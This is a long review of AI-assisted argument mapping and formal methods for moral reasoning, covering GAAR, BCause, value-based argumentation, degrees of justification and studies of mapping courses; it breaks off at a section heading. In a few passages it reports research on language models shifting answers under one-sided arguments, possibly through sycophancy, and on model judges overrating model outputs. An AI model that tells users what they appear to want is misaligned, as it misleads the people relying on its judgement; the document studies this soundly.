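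Ryu and colleagues scored GAAR on validity (whether the conclusion follows) and on faithfulness. All its reconstructions were valid, as were those of AAR, their earlier engine for reviews of AI conference papers. This is as expected, since both engines revise their output until the solver accepts it. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model GAAR uses, produced valid reconstructions 59% of the time, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting did so 81% of the time.

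To assess faithfulness, a judge compared two reconstructions of the same argument and picked the more faithful one. Excluding ties, AAR's version beat GAAR's 21% of the time, while versions from plain prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 beat it 45% and 49% of the time. GAAR therefore improves logic substantially but is only slightly more faithful to what the writer meant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge. A human expert found 89% of its decisions on faithfulness and 207 of 209 translations into logic correct. These checks are reassuring, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It cites 2,000 expert evaluations in which model judges consistently overrated models' answers, and it recommends that human raters check individual passages.

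### Guided Sensemaking and BCause

GAAR works on one finished argument at a time. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for a group of people who are still working out what they think. It divides the work among three AI agents, which are programs that each use a language model for a particular job. An organiser posts a question, and participants answer in ordinary prose. While a participant writes, the Reflector extracts claims and reasons and draws them as a personal map, which it updates after each revision. The Socratic Guide asks about gaps and unexamined assumptions and may suggest publications to read. Participants cannot reply to it, but they can revise their text or ignore the question. When a participant submits the text, the Curator adds it to a shared map, groups related arguments and merges near-duplicates, while keeping links to the original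 posts.

The paper's example shows how easily the Reflector can add to what someone wrote. A student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The Reflector records the claim that collaborative editing is confusing, with information overload as the reason. That is a sensible guess, but the student did not give that reason, and wrote "can be" rather than "is". The student can see the map and correct it by rewriting the text before anyone else reads it, which is a useful safeguard as long as the student notices the change.

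In their June 2026 paper, Bhatia and colleagues present a design but report no user trial. They leave for future work whether people learn from the tool, whether it resists bias and whether it can handle large groups.

BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University in Britain, is more developed. It takes the transcript of a meeting and proposes a map in a simple version of IBIS, the notation that starts from a question (Anastasiou and De Liddo, *BCause*, 2025). A moderator chooses some settings beforehand, then previews and corrects the map before it becomes part of the online discussion.

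BCause has also been piloted, but the pilot did not include its maps. Since February 2025, residents of Milan's Municipio 9 district have been able to report local problems to a bot on the messaging app Telegram. A language model sorts each report by the municipal service responsible, and the resident confirms or rejects its choice. Sorting these reports is much easier than mapping a moral argument. Anastasiou and De Liddo call the pilot effective but give no figures, and they leave tests of the maps' accuracy to future work.

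### Where the builder's moral judgement enters

Even a tool that avoided the errors above would need someone to make moral choices, starting with the root claim. The widower's paragraph supports "the law should let doctors help", so a model that reads only his text will probably put that at the top. An organiser could instead choose "the state should guarantee every dying patient relief from pain". His wife's death then becomes a reason for better palliative care, with assisted dying as one of several possible responses. Readers of the two maps could come away with different ideas of what the debate is about, even if both maps represent every claim accurately.

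The builder also has a good deal of influence through the wording of the premises it supplies, because there are so many of them. Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments, and on average 41% of the premises in a reconstruction were unstated in the original argument. For arguments from the debate website ProCon, the figure was 45%. A narrowly worded premise is less open to counterexamples than a broad one, as in the abortion case. If a tool gave one side narrow premises and the other side broad ones, the side with the broad premises would appear to have a weaker case, even though every reconstruction was logically valid.

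The fallacy check raises a similar problem. Part of the dispute is whether abortion and contraception are morally equivalent. GAAR uses the label "false equivalence" only to guide its own reconstruction, but a tool that showed users the label would favor one side.

How a builder merges reasons affects how strong each position looks. Suppose a consultation on assisted dying receives several religious objections: that life is a gift from God, that suffering can have meaning, and that killing breaks a commandment. A secular builder might put these in one box but give autonomy, dignity and control separate boxes as reasons in favour. A religious builder might do the reverse. Since readers tend to notice how many boxes each side has, the builder needs a rule for when two reasons count as the same. One possible rule is to merge two claims only if every reply to one is also a reply to the other.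 This rule would keep pressure from relatives separate from the feeling of being a burden.

Someone must also decide which arguments to include. In BCause, the moderator sets how many positions the software extracts per issue, from three to ten, and how many arguments it extracts per position, from one to four. A separate control adjusts the balance between supporting and opposing arguments. If a meeting produced eight good objections to a position and two good reasons for it, showing equal numbers of each would leave out most of the objections. Showing all ten would make the result depend on who came to the meeting. Anastasiou and De Liddo leave this choice to the moderator, so it is at least made deliberately.

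An experiment with small models suggests that letting a model choose what is worth including can work badly. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to write critical questions, which bring out the assumptions behind an argument's premises, about passages from political debates. One model wrote eight questions about each passage and another picked the three it judged most useful. On the practice data, 59% of the picks were useful, compared with 56% for a random choice and 94% for a perfect one. These figures are rough because the automatic scoring could not classify about a quarter of the questions. They still suggest that the first model wrote enough useful questions but the second was poor at recognising them.

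### Does each side get equally good arguments?

A tool that writes arguments, rather than only extracting them, should write them equally well for each side. There is little evidence on whether models do this. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 write more than a thousand arguments for or against debate topics, but used them as training material and did not compare the sides. Ajjour and colleagues scored most of the arguments their models generated by similarity to a reference text, which does not show whether one side's case was stronger or more varied. In a better test, a model would argue both sides of the same moral questions, and supporters of each side would rate the case for their own view and list the reasons it left out.

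A language model building an argument map might record an objection as a serious reason when one contributor raises it and overlook it when another does. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this. The audit used debates from the website Debate.org and conversations generated by language models. As its title indicates, a model's receptiveness to an argument varied with who made it and with their politics. The audit examined debates rather than maps, so a similar bias in mapping is only a possibility.

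The order and selection of material may also matter. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five open models 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one side. The study used 132 arguments, three to seven per question. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the study took the majority answer as the model's response.

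The arguments changed many answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of the questions without the arguments and to 60% when given them in a single block. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 10% to 43%. Still, most answers across all the models and formats stayed negative or neutral. When the models had to confirm a stated view with a yes or no, the arguments had almost no effect.

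Arguments taken from a different question worked much less well. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments explains most of the effect, rather than sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user. The comparison doesn't establish this, because relevant arguments also show the model which answer the user probably wants. Replacing them with arguments about another topic removes both the relevant content and that cue.

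Either explanation is a problem for a mapping tool. The widower's paragraph mostly argues for one side, and a model that has just read it may favour his view when it adds premises or ranks objections. The experiment measured answers to questions, not argument maps, so it is unknown how far maps would shift. A cautious builder could process each submission separately and give the model both sides' material before asking it to compare anything.

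### What builders have tried

The most common remedy is human review. In BCause, a moderator corrects each map and approves each report before policymakers see it, though Anastasiou and De Liddo acknowledge that this could overload moderators. A moderator can catch wrong wording by comparing a box with the transcript, but would have to reread the whole transcript to notice a missing argument. Moderators will also have their own opinions on questions such as assisted dying.

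Links back to the source text make the reviewer's job easier and let readers check the map themselves. They would show that the student's "can be" had become "is". But a premise the model supplied has no source text to link to. GAAR initially marks such premises as implicit, but in the abortion example the final version omits the mark. Keeping it would take almost no effort and would show readers which claims the model added.

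Another safeguard is to have each side check its own arguments. Guided Sensemaking partly does this by showing participants their personal map before they submit, but it gives them no way to reverse a merge afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* goes further by proposing explicit ways to contest a system's output and records that trace that output back to people's contributions. A builder could combine these ideas by asking opponents of assisted dying whether the map states their objections as they would, and asking supporters the same about their reasons. That would catch a badly worded premise or an unfair merge. If the two sides could not agree on the root claim, the builder could publish a map for each version so readers could compare them.

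## Working out what a person's own values imply

Readers of a finished argument map still have to work out what they should conclude from it, and a program can do part of this. If the sister enters which claims she accepts, or which of two values matters more to her, the program can calculate which conclusions she can hold without contradicting herself. Her brother can enter his own answers on the same map and get a different result, so no moral view has to be built into the program. However, the result depends heavily on which arguments the map contains, as a case with only four arguments shows.

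### Which arguments survive

Much of this work builds on a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Its example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second replies that the first government does not recognise his either. At this point neither has won. The first then says that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the quarrel stops there, the first speaker wins.

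Dung's formal version, called an argumentation framework, consists only of a set of arguments, without their content, and a record of which ones attack which. A group of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible group that is not part of any larger admissible group. It represents a full position that someone could hold consistently and defend against every argument on the map.

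Suppose a map of assisted dying has two arguments:

- A: the law should allow assisted dying, because patients' autonomy matters.
- B: the law should not allow it, because vulnerable people need protection.

A and B attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one containing only A and the other only B. Dung also defines a more cautious alternative, the grounded extension, which starts from arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever they defend. Here it is empty because both arguments are attacked. *Value-based Argumentation* points out that a framework of this kind either lets people believe whichever side of a dilemma they like or lets them believe neither, and gives them no reason to choose one side over the other.

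### Ranking the values

Trevor Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, looks for that reason in people's values. In his example, one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides agree on what the taxes would do and think equality and enterprise are good, so they disagree only about which matters more.

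Bench-Capon therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and gives each audience a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. The program can then delete the failed attacks and apply Dung's definitions to the rest. On the map with A and B, someone who puts autonomy first keeps A, and someone who puts protection first keeps B.

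We can now add C, the factual claim that safeguards stop anyone from being pressured into dying. C attacks B. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because he regards denying facts that conflict with one's values as wishful thinking. C therefore defeats B for both audiences. Without C, B would defeat A for the audience that puts protection first, but with B defeated, both audiences must accept A. Bench-Capon calls such an argument "objectively acceptable", which means only that it survives every ranking of the values on this map.

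The last argument, D, is that doctors applying such safeguards have often missed signs of pressure. D attacks C, and nothing on the map attacks D. Since C and D are both factual claims, the attack succeeds and C is defeated. This restores B, so the audiences disagree again.

| Arguments on the map | Accepted if autonomy comes first | Accepted if protection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B |
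| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | A, D | B, D |

If the map leaves out D, it shows everyone's values supporting legalisation, when in fact their values lead them to disagree. The program would report that the brother's own values require him to accept the law, and every step of its calculation would be correct. He could find the mistake only by noticing that an argument was missing. Language models can easily drop an objection when they extract or merge claims, so this could happen by accident.

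Bench-Capon is open about this weakness. He assumes that the two sides agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which others. In his main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of hers. One argument says that Hal was justified because his life was in danger. An opponent can reply that he endangered Carla's life, and a defender can answer that she had plenty of insulin. But if someone then claims that she did not, a determined critic can believe whichever claim suits him. Bench-Capon concludes that anyone who wants to persuade others that Hal was justified must either exclude this doubt when describing the case or settle the facts first.

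Bench-Capon's earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, offers rules of thumb for choosing which arguments to add when someone wants a particular argument to come out as acceptable. An advocate may choose arguments this way, but a tool that claims not to take sides can't. A person reading a map of arguments that someone else has made should remember that its maker could have chosen them to favor a particular result.

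The opposite mistake is also possible. Dung's test is whether an argument has an answer on the map, so a baseless D that nobody has rebutted works as well as a carefully documented one. Someone has to check the evidence before a claim is labeled a fact. It is also doubtful that C itself should be labeled a fact. If safeguards miss three cases of pressure in ten thousand, the sister may say that they work and the brother that they don't. Treating C as a fact would then rank her standard of acceptable risk above all his values.

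If the evidence is uncertain, the mapmaker can let C and D attack each other. The sister, who puts autonomy first, then accepts A whichever claim is true, while her brother, who puts protection first, accepts A if C is true and B if D is true. A good study of the safeguards might therefore change his vote but would not change hers. Showing them this seems more useful than giving them a verdict.

### Counting coherent positions

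In the ranking method, an argument is either accepted or rejected. Gregor Betz, who helped draw the climate engineering maps, has proposed a measure that comes in degrees. *On degrees of justification* (Betz 2009) defines a claim's degree of justification as the share of coherent positions in which the claim is true.

A complete position marks every claim on the map as true or false. In *Revamping Hypothetico-Deductivism* (2011), Betz calls it coherent if it meets three conditions: equivalent claims get the same mark, contradictory claims get opposite marks, and an argument's conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. Consider a map with four claims:

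- a: the patient's wish should decide.
- s: safeguards work.
- v: protection comes first.
- p: the law should allow assisted dying.

The map also has two arguments. The first is that a and s together imply p. The second is that v and not-s together imply not-p, meaning that if protection comes first and the safeguards do not work, the law should not allow assisted dying.

Four claims, each true or false, give 16 positions. The first argument rules out the two in which a and s are true but p is false. The second rules out the two in which v and p are true but s is false. Twelve coherent positions remain:

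| Safeguards | Value | Coherent positions | Positions with p true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | a is true | 2 | 2 |
| Work | a is false | 4 | 2 |
| Do not work | v is true | 2 | 0 |
| Do not work | v is false | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 6 |

The degree of justification of p is 6/12, or 1/2. If we assume safeguards work, the program keeps only the six positions in which s is true. Four of them include p, so the degree rises to 2/3. For a person who also accepts a, two positions remain and both include p, so the degree is 1 and she cannot reject p without contradicting herself.

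The positions can be more informative than the fraction. Suppose the sister accepts both a and v, because she thinks that the patient's wish should decide and also that protection comes first. Two coherent positions remain. In one, the safeguards work and the law should allow assisted dying. In the other, neither is true. The degree of p is 1/2, the same as for someone who has accepted nothing, but she has learned that her conclusion depends entirely on the safeguards, which she could not have learned from the number alone.

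Betz argues that a high degree of justification is a reason to believe a claim because it makes a person's overall position more robust. Someone who holds a claim that is true in most coherent positions can change her mind about many other things and still keep it. In the 2011 paper, Betz cautiously adds that simulated debates suggest a link between high degrees of justification and closeness to the truth. For moral claims, the argument from robustness is easier to defend than this link, because there is no agreed way to check whether a moral claim is true.

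### What equal counting assumes

The formula gives every coherent position the same weight. The software package taupy calculates these degrees, and its documentation, *Degrees of justification*, interprets a claim's degree as the chance that the claim is true in a coherent position drawn at random, with each position equally likely. Betz says that his theory does not require the positions to be equally likely. Even so, a user who sees "1/2" beside a claim will probably read it as a probability.

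On the map above, four of the 12 coherent positions reject both a and v. Few people in the debate would reject both the claim that the patient's wish should decide and the claim that protection comes first, yet these positions make up a third of the count. Weighting the positions equally resembles the principle of indifference. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack states it as a rule against believing one thing more than another without more reason to. Novack defends the principle but reports that many people think counterexamples have refuted it.

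One difficulty is that the result depends on how the mapmaker divides up the claims. Suppose the mapmaker replaces "safeguards work" with two claims, that doctors detect pressure from relatives and that they detect depression, and treats the safeguards as working only if both are true. The map now has 24 coherent positions, and p is true in ten of them, so the degree of p falls from 1/2 to 5/12 although nobody has learned anything new about assisted dying. This happens because the split adds ways for the safeguards to fail, and the formula gives each of them as much weight as success.

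Adding arguments also changes the result. If the original map gains a claim r, that the law would comfort people who never use it, and an argument from r alone to p, the degree of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3 before anyone has said whether r is true. If everyone then marks r as false, the degree returns to 1/2. Betz regards this sensitivity as an advantage, because the case for a claim should change as a debate goes on. That is reasonable when the new argument is serious, but a campaign could also raise the degree of a claim it favors by adding many weak arguments, unless users went through them and marked the false premises.

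A user could instead state how strongly they believe each claim. In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, Betz treats arguments as constraints on these degrees of belief. If the sister is certain of a and v and 90% confident that safeguards work, she has to be 90% confident that the law should allow assisted dying. She might object that a one in ten chance of failure is far too high. In that case the premises did not express what she believes, and she should replace them with a claim about how reliable the safeguards would have to be.

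### Adjusting principles and judgements together

So far the program has taken the person's beliefs as given, but people who see what their beliefs imply sometimes decide that one of them is wrong. Reflective equilibrium, which Delphi's developers invoked in their defence, is a method for revising beliefs. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later brought it into ethics.

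Suppose the sister thinks the law should let a doctor help a dying woman in unrelievable pain end her life, but not a healthy man of 25 whose partner has left him. She tries the principle that the law should respect any competent adult's settled wish to die. This fits her first judgement but conflicts with the second, so she restricts the principle to people whose suffering no treatment relieves. It still covers a patient in untreatable pain with decades to live, whom she had wanted to exclude. On reflection, she may decide that the principle is right and that she was wrong to exclude the patient. She keeps revising both her principles and her judgements in this way until they agree.

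Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, held that people make considered judgements at every level of generality, not only about particular cases. "Everyone's life matters equally" can be a judgement if the person already believes it. A principle here means a proposal for organising those beliefs.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a model that a computer can run. The model represents a person's beliefs about a topic as a set of commitments, and the principles as a theory. The program chooses a theory that suits the initial commitments, adjusts the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats both steps. DebateLab@KIT, Betz's research group, lists three aims that the program has to balance. "Account" is how well the theory fits the commitments. "Systematicity" favours a theory that covers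 a lot with few principles. "Faithfulness" favours staying close to what the person believed at the start.

The aims often conflict. A single principle about respecting wishes is more systematic than one with a list of exceptions, but it does not fit the sister's judgement about the heartbroken man. A program that gives systematicity a lot of weight may recommend dropping that judgement, while one that gives faithfulness more weight may keep it and produce a messier theory. By setting these weights, the builder decides how readily users should give up their convictions for a neater principle.

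DebateLab@KIT reports that the process always reaches a fixed point, where further steps change nothing. Beisbart and colleagues also found that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments, as supporters of the method had claimed. The improvement must be in something the model represents, such as fit with a theory, because the program cannot independently check what is morally true. The model is still under study, and *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) reports numerical tests of it and related models, run to examine and develop the method.

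Two people who both follow the method may still end up disagreeing. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many restrictions on how its members deliberated. This is a problem for a tool meant to produce agreement, but it also suggests that a tool meant to help each person think can use the method without pushing everyone towards the same conclusion.

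### People without a fixed ranking

Many people could not say whether autonomy matters more than protection, and they may distrust a program that makes them choose. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) defines an audience as a complete ranking of the values, but *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows partial rankings, which leave some values uncompared. Under Bench-Capon's rule, an attack succeeds if the two arguments' values are unranked relative to each other. An undecided person looking at A and B therefore gets two defensible positions and no recommendation, which correctly reflects her indecision. If the map contains C but not D, she must accept A even though she has not ranked the values, and adding D makes her undecided again.

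A program can also try every possible ranking of the values and report which conclusions hold under all of them. With two values there are only two rankings, but with five there are 120. Bench-Capon thinks two values are enough for many disputes.

People who rank their values differently from case to case are harder to represent. Someone may put autonomy first for a dying woman of 80 and protection first for a depressed man of 20, and many people would find that sensible. The program could split "autonomy" into "autonomy of the dying" and "autonomy of the healthy". But if it keeps splitting values until every argument has its own, the ranking only restates which arguments the person prefers and no longer explains why.

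A ranking can't express amounts either. Someone who ranks autonomy above protection keeps A whether the law would lead to one death under pressure or to a thousand. The sister puts autonomy first, but she never said she would do so however many such deaths there were. Labelling each argument with one value is also a problem, because an argument for better palliative care could promote both autonomy and protection. *Preference based argumentation* extends Bench-Capon's theory to arguments that promote several values, but someone still has to decide how much each value counts.

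One reply is that a program doesn't have to ask for a ranking at the start. Bench-Capon notes that people may reveal their rankings during a dialogue. A tool could show the sister that putting protection first would commit her to banning assisted dying on the evidence in D, and ask whether she accepts this. If she doesn't, she has learned something about her values, and she can revise the ranking as she would revise a principle in reflective equilibrium. Her answer will still depend on which cases the tool shows her.

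### Giving up the better belief

People can also become consistent by giving up the wrong belief. Suppose a man believes that the patient's wish should decide, that protection comes first, that the safeguards do not work, and that the law should allow assisted dying. These beliefs are inconsistent on the four-claim map, because if protection comes first and the safeguards do not work, the law should not allow assisted dying. He can resolve this with a single change, by opposing legalization, no longer putting protection first, or deciding that the safeguards work after all.

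All three repairs produce a coherent position, but they are not equally good. If his only reason for deciding that the safeguards work is that he wants the law, he is fooling himself. Bench-Capon's rule that facts outrank values is meant to prevent this, and a tool could apply it by asking for evidence before it lets anyone change a factual claim. Choosing between the other two repairs is harder because both concern values. A slaveholder who believed that all people have equal rights could also have made his beliefs consistent by giving up that one and keeping his slaves.

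Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. The formal model also includes the aim of faithfulness, so dropping initial commitments lowers the score. This would count against the slaveholder's repair, but it would equally protect his prejudices if he had started with them. No formula based only on a person's existing beliefs can determine which of them deserve protection.

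The objection is strong against any program that repairs beliefs automatically, but weaker against one that lists the possible repairs and lets the user choose. Even then, the order of the list matters, since a tired user may take the first option. The program could also ask users how confident they are in each belief before showing them the conflict, so that they can't quietly lower their confidence in whichever belief has become inconvenient.

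### A system that shows the user the price

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this kind of calculation for a user. The program is meant to disentangle ethical conflicts and leave the decision to a person. The paper contrasts it with earlier systems such as MedEthEx, which learned its decision rules from biomedical ethicists' intuitions about training cases. The new program gives no ethical principle more weight than another in advance, and it assigns numbers only to the facts of the case.

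In their example, a care robot brings medication to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. The program starts from the principles of respecting the patient's autonomy and acting for her good. Experts write rules that connect these principles to actions. Under the rules, respecting autonomy means not giving the medication if she refuses it, and acting for her good means giving it if the risk to her health is high. Without weights, the program finds two solutions, each of which satisfies one principle and violates the other. If the patient had not refused, giving the medication would satisfy both.

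The weighted version scores the risk of physical harm at 7 out of 10 and the patient's reluctance at 9. The user can set an "inconsistency budget", the amount of conflict between principles she will tolerate. With a budget of zero, the program returns the same two solutions. With a budget of 7, it also returns a third, which keeps both principles and supports both actions. The robot can't carry out this third solution, since it can't both give and withhold the medication, but its level of inconsistency shows how serious the conflict is. Not giving the medication scores 9 and giving it scores 7, so Baldi and colleagues say the program slightly recommends respecting the refusal. A human operator can override this.

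The program still weighs the principles against each other. It compares a score for risk with a score for reluctance, and someone had to decide that 9 points of reluctance outweigh 7 points of risk. A doctor who thought a strong refusal should score only 6 when a life is in danger would get the opposite recommendation. Her moral view would enter the calculation as a measurement, and another user would be less likely to question it than if she had openly ranked beneficence above autonomy.

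The example also leaves out an argument many doctors would make, that the patient's reduced mental capacity makes it less clear whether her refusal expresses her own settled wishes. The program uses her reduced capacity to raise her risk score but leaves the weight on her refusal at 9. On a map, the missing argument would be an attack on the step from her refusal to respecting her autonomy, and it could change the recommendation. Baldi and colleagues have released their code and plan to apply the method to more realistic cases, such as medical triage. They report no trial with users, so it is unknown whether people shown the competing solutions and what each one sacrifices would think about them or simply follow the higher number.

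## Whether argument mapping improves reasoning

The sister and brother could study an accurate map of the assisted dying debate and still reason about it no better than before. Most research on mapping has tested students who learn to draw maps, and it is easy to read more into the results than the tests measured. A map could help the sister in at least four ways:

- She may understand an argument better, and be able to say which premises her brother's case needs and how they fit together.
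- She may judge arguments better, holding his to the same standard as her own.
- She may state his case fairly, in words he would accept.
- She may revise her own view for good reasons, so that a sound objection moves her and a weak one doesn't.

Improving one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A skilled debater may understand every argument on the map and still use her skill mainly to find faults in the ones she dislikes.

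### University courses in mapping

In the late 1990s, a group at the University of Melbourne began teaching critical thinking through argument maps. Students spent most of a semester mapping arguments with purpose-built software, and their test scores rose far more than those of students at nearby Monash University. But Tim van Gelder had developed the method, the software and the course materials, and was the only lecturer. A method's creator can raise results through enthusiasm alone, so another teacher might not have achieved the same gains.

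*Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) tests whether the gains in van Gelder's argument-mapping classes depended on having him as the teacher. Twardy, an inexperienced lecturer from another university who had been sceptical of the method, replaced him and taught a first-year class of about 135. The students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the semester, half beginning with one version and half with the other. In a typical question, Susan and Andrew both eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner, and students have to work out what must be true. The class gained 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), compared with about 0.8 in van Gelder's classes. That would lift an average student above roughly three quarters of the starting scores.

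This makes it unlikely that the founder's enthusiasm explains the whole gain, although van Gelder still ran two of the nine tutorials. The study had no control group, so Twardy compared the class with published figures. In those figures, students gain about 0.34 standard deviations in their first year at university, and perhaps half that in a semester. A critical thinking course at McMaster University in Canada had produced a gain of 0.5. Twardy acknowledges that the classes compared differed in lecturer, size, ability and motivation as well as in whether they used maps.

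Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The average gain, weighted by study size, was about 0.7, and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. Other reviews had put the gain from a semester at university at 0.11 and the gain from critical thinking courses in general at 0.34, about half the figure for mapping courses.

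That comparison uses averages from different students and tests. Many of the 26 studies were unpublished. Including them guards against counting only the successes that reached a journal, but it makes the average harder to check. The higher figure for intensive courses may not come from the extra mapping, because those courses also had more homework and more expert instructors. Van Gelder wrote that nobody had yet run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or a similar course without maps.

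The size of the gain also depends on the test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) discusses research in which students took both the California test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The students showed the usual gain on the California test, but the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large. If van Gelder's pooled figure also shrank to a third, it would be a little over 0.2, which is small by the rule of thumb he uses.

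Cullen and colleagues say the reason for the gap is unknown, but they suspect that students may do better on the second California test partly because they remember questions from the first, since the two versions share some identical or barely altered ones. Twardy argues that this kind of practice cannot explain why mapping classes beat other classes, which also took the test twice. That is a fair reply about the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the gain is smaller on a different test.

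### The Princeton seminars

Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT questions in their study and added a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in classes of 15. They mapped passages of academic philosophy, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" and Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die", and received written feedback every week. By the end of the semester, they answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start. The control group, 56 other first-year students, improved by about 0.5, a change small enough to be due to chance. The seminar students' gain was larger by 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

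This was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Students had to apply for the seminar, and the researchers looked for control students among those who had wanted a place when the classes were full. Such students make a better comparison than ones with no interest in the subject, but the groups could still have differed in ways that affect improvement. The seminar students started lower, with 15.9 correct answers against 17.4. That gap could be due to chance, but students who start lower have more room to improve. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

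Motivation may account for some of the rest, because the seminar students may have tried harder on the second test. Most of the control students took the tests for $20, whereas the seminar students had just finished a course that they rated 4.9 out of 5, and the number of them who planned to major in philosophy had quadrupled.

They had also practised a great deal. The course aimed for at least ten hours of argument analysis a week, or about 120 hours in all, while the control group had no special training in analysing arguments. Another course with small classes, weekly feedback and 120 hours of close reading might have worked as well using only prose. Cullen and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the intensive teaching. This problem is common in the field. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2016), in *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific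 Diagramming Tools on Writing*, note that most studies of argument diagrams compare using them with not using them.

The LSAT result is therefore good evidence that a long course built around mapping can teach students to analyse arguments, but it provides little evidence about whether spending an evening with a map before a vote would help someone reason better.

A smaller comparison in the same study tested understanding of particular texts. A grader who did not know which course the students had taken read 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a large introductory lecture course, on the same readings and topics. On a nine-point scale, the seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments and 6.9 for presenting them accurately, compared with 5.8 and 5.5 for the lecture course essays. The grader's ratings for understanding, accuracy and structure were so closely correlated that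 they may reflect one overall impression. Only 15 essays came from the seminar, and small-group teaching could also explain much of the difference. Still, of these course results, this comparison comes closest to showing that mapping helps people understand the kind of argument found in moral disputes.

### Bias towards one's own side

The sister could do well on the LSAT questions and still dismiss every argument her brother makes. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, tested for this kind of bias in a pilot experiment about building a wall on the southern US border. They suspected that people find prose arguments hard to follow and replace them with simplified versions shaped by their existing opinions. A map might reduce the bias by making the argument easier to follow.

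The researchers recruited North Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to read the same argument in prose or as a map. The argument favoured the wall and was adapted from an essay which holds that a wall is morally no different from a visa requirement. The researchers chose this side because people on the website lean liberal and most would want to reject it. Before and after reading, participants gave their views on the wall and on people who disagreed with them. They also rated how intelligent the argument was. The published statistics imply about 190 participants.

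Opponents of the wall who read the prose rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but prior opinion did not predict the rating among people who read the map. Opponents rated the mapped argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than the prose one. Cullen and Sharma then tested whether simply looking like a diagram made the argument seem more intelligent, using a jumbled map with the same claims in the wrong places. The bias returned, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 7 from opponents and 4.8 from supporters.

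The jumbled map is a clever control, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the prose on any measure, even though only the prose contained an argument. People who read the prose may have hardly taken in the argument, as the researchers had suspected, or the groups may have been too small to show a real difference. Scores from the comprehension quiz could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the report does not give them. It also does not directly compare the proper map with the jumbled one.

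The evidence about hostility was weaker. Opponents of the wall who scored poorly on a short test of whether people question their first intuitions had a less negative view of its supporters after reading the map than after reading the prose. The difference was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but it did not appear among opponents who scored well. Because the effect appeared in only one subgroup of a pilot with many measures, it may well be due to chance. Cullen and Sharma planned to repeat the experiment with other topics before drawing conclusions.

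Even if the main result holds up, a smaller gap between opponents' and supporters' ratings does not show that either side judged the argument correctly, because both could rate it too generously. A stronger test would include a good and a bad argument for each side and check whether maps helped readers tell them apart.

### Mapping platforms compared with forums

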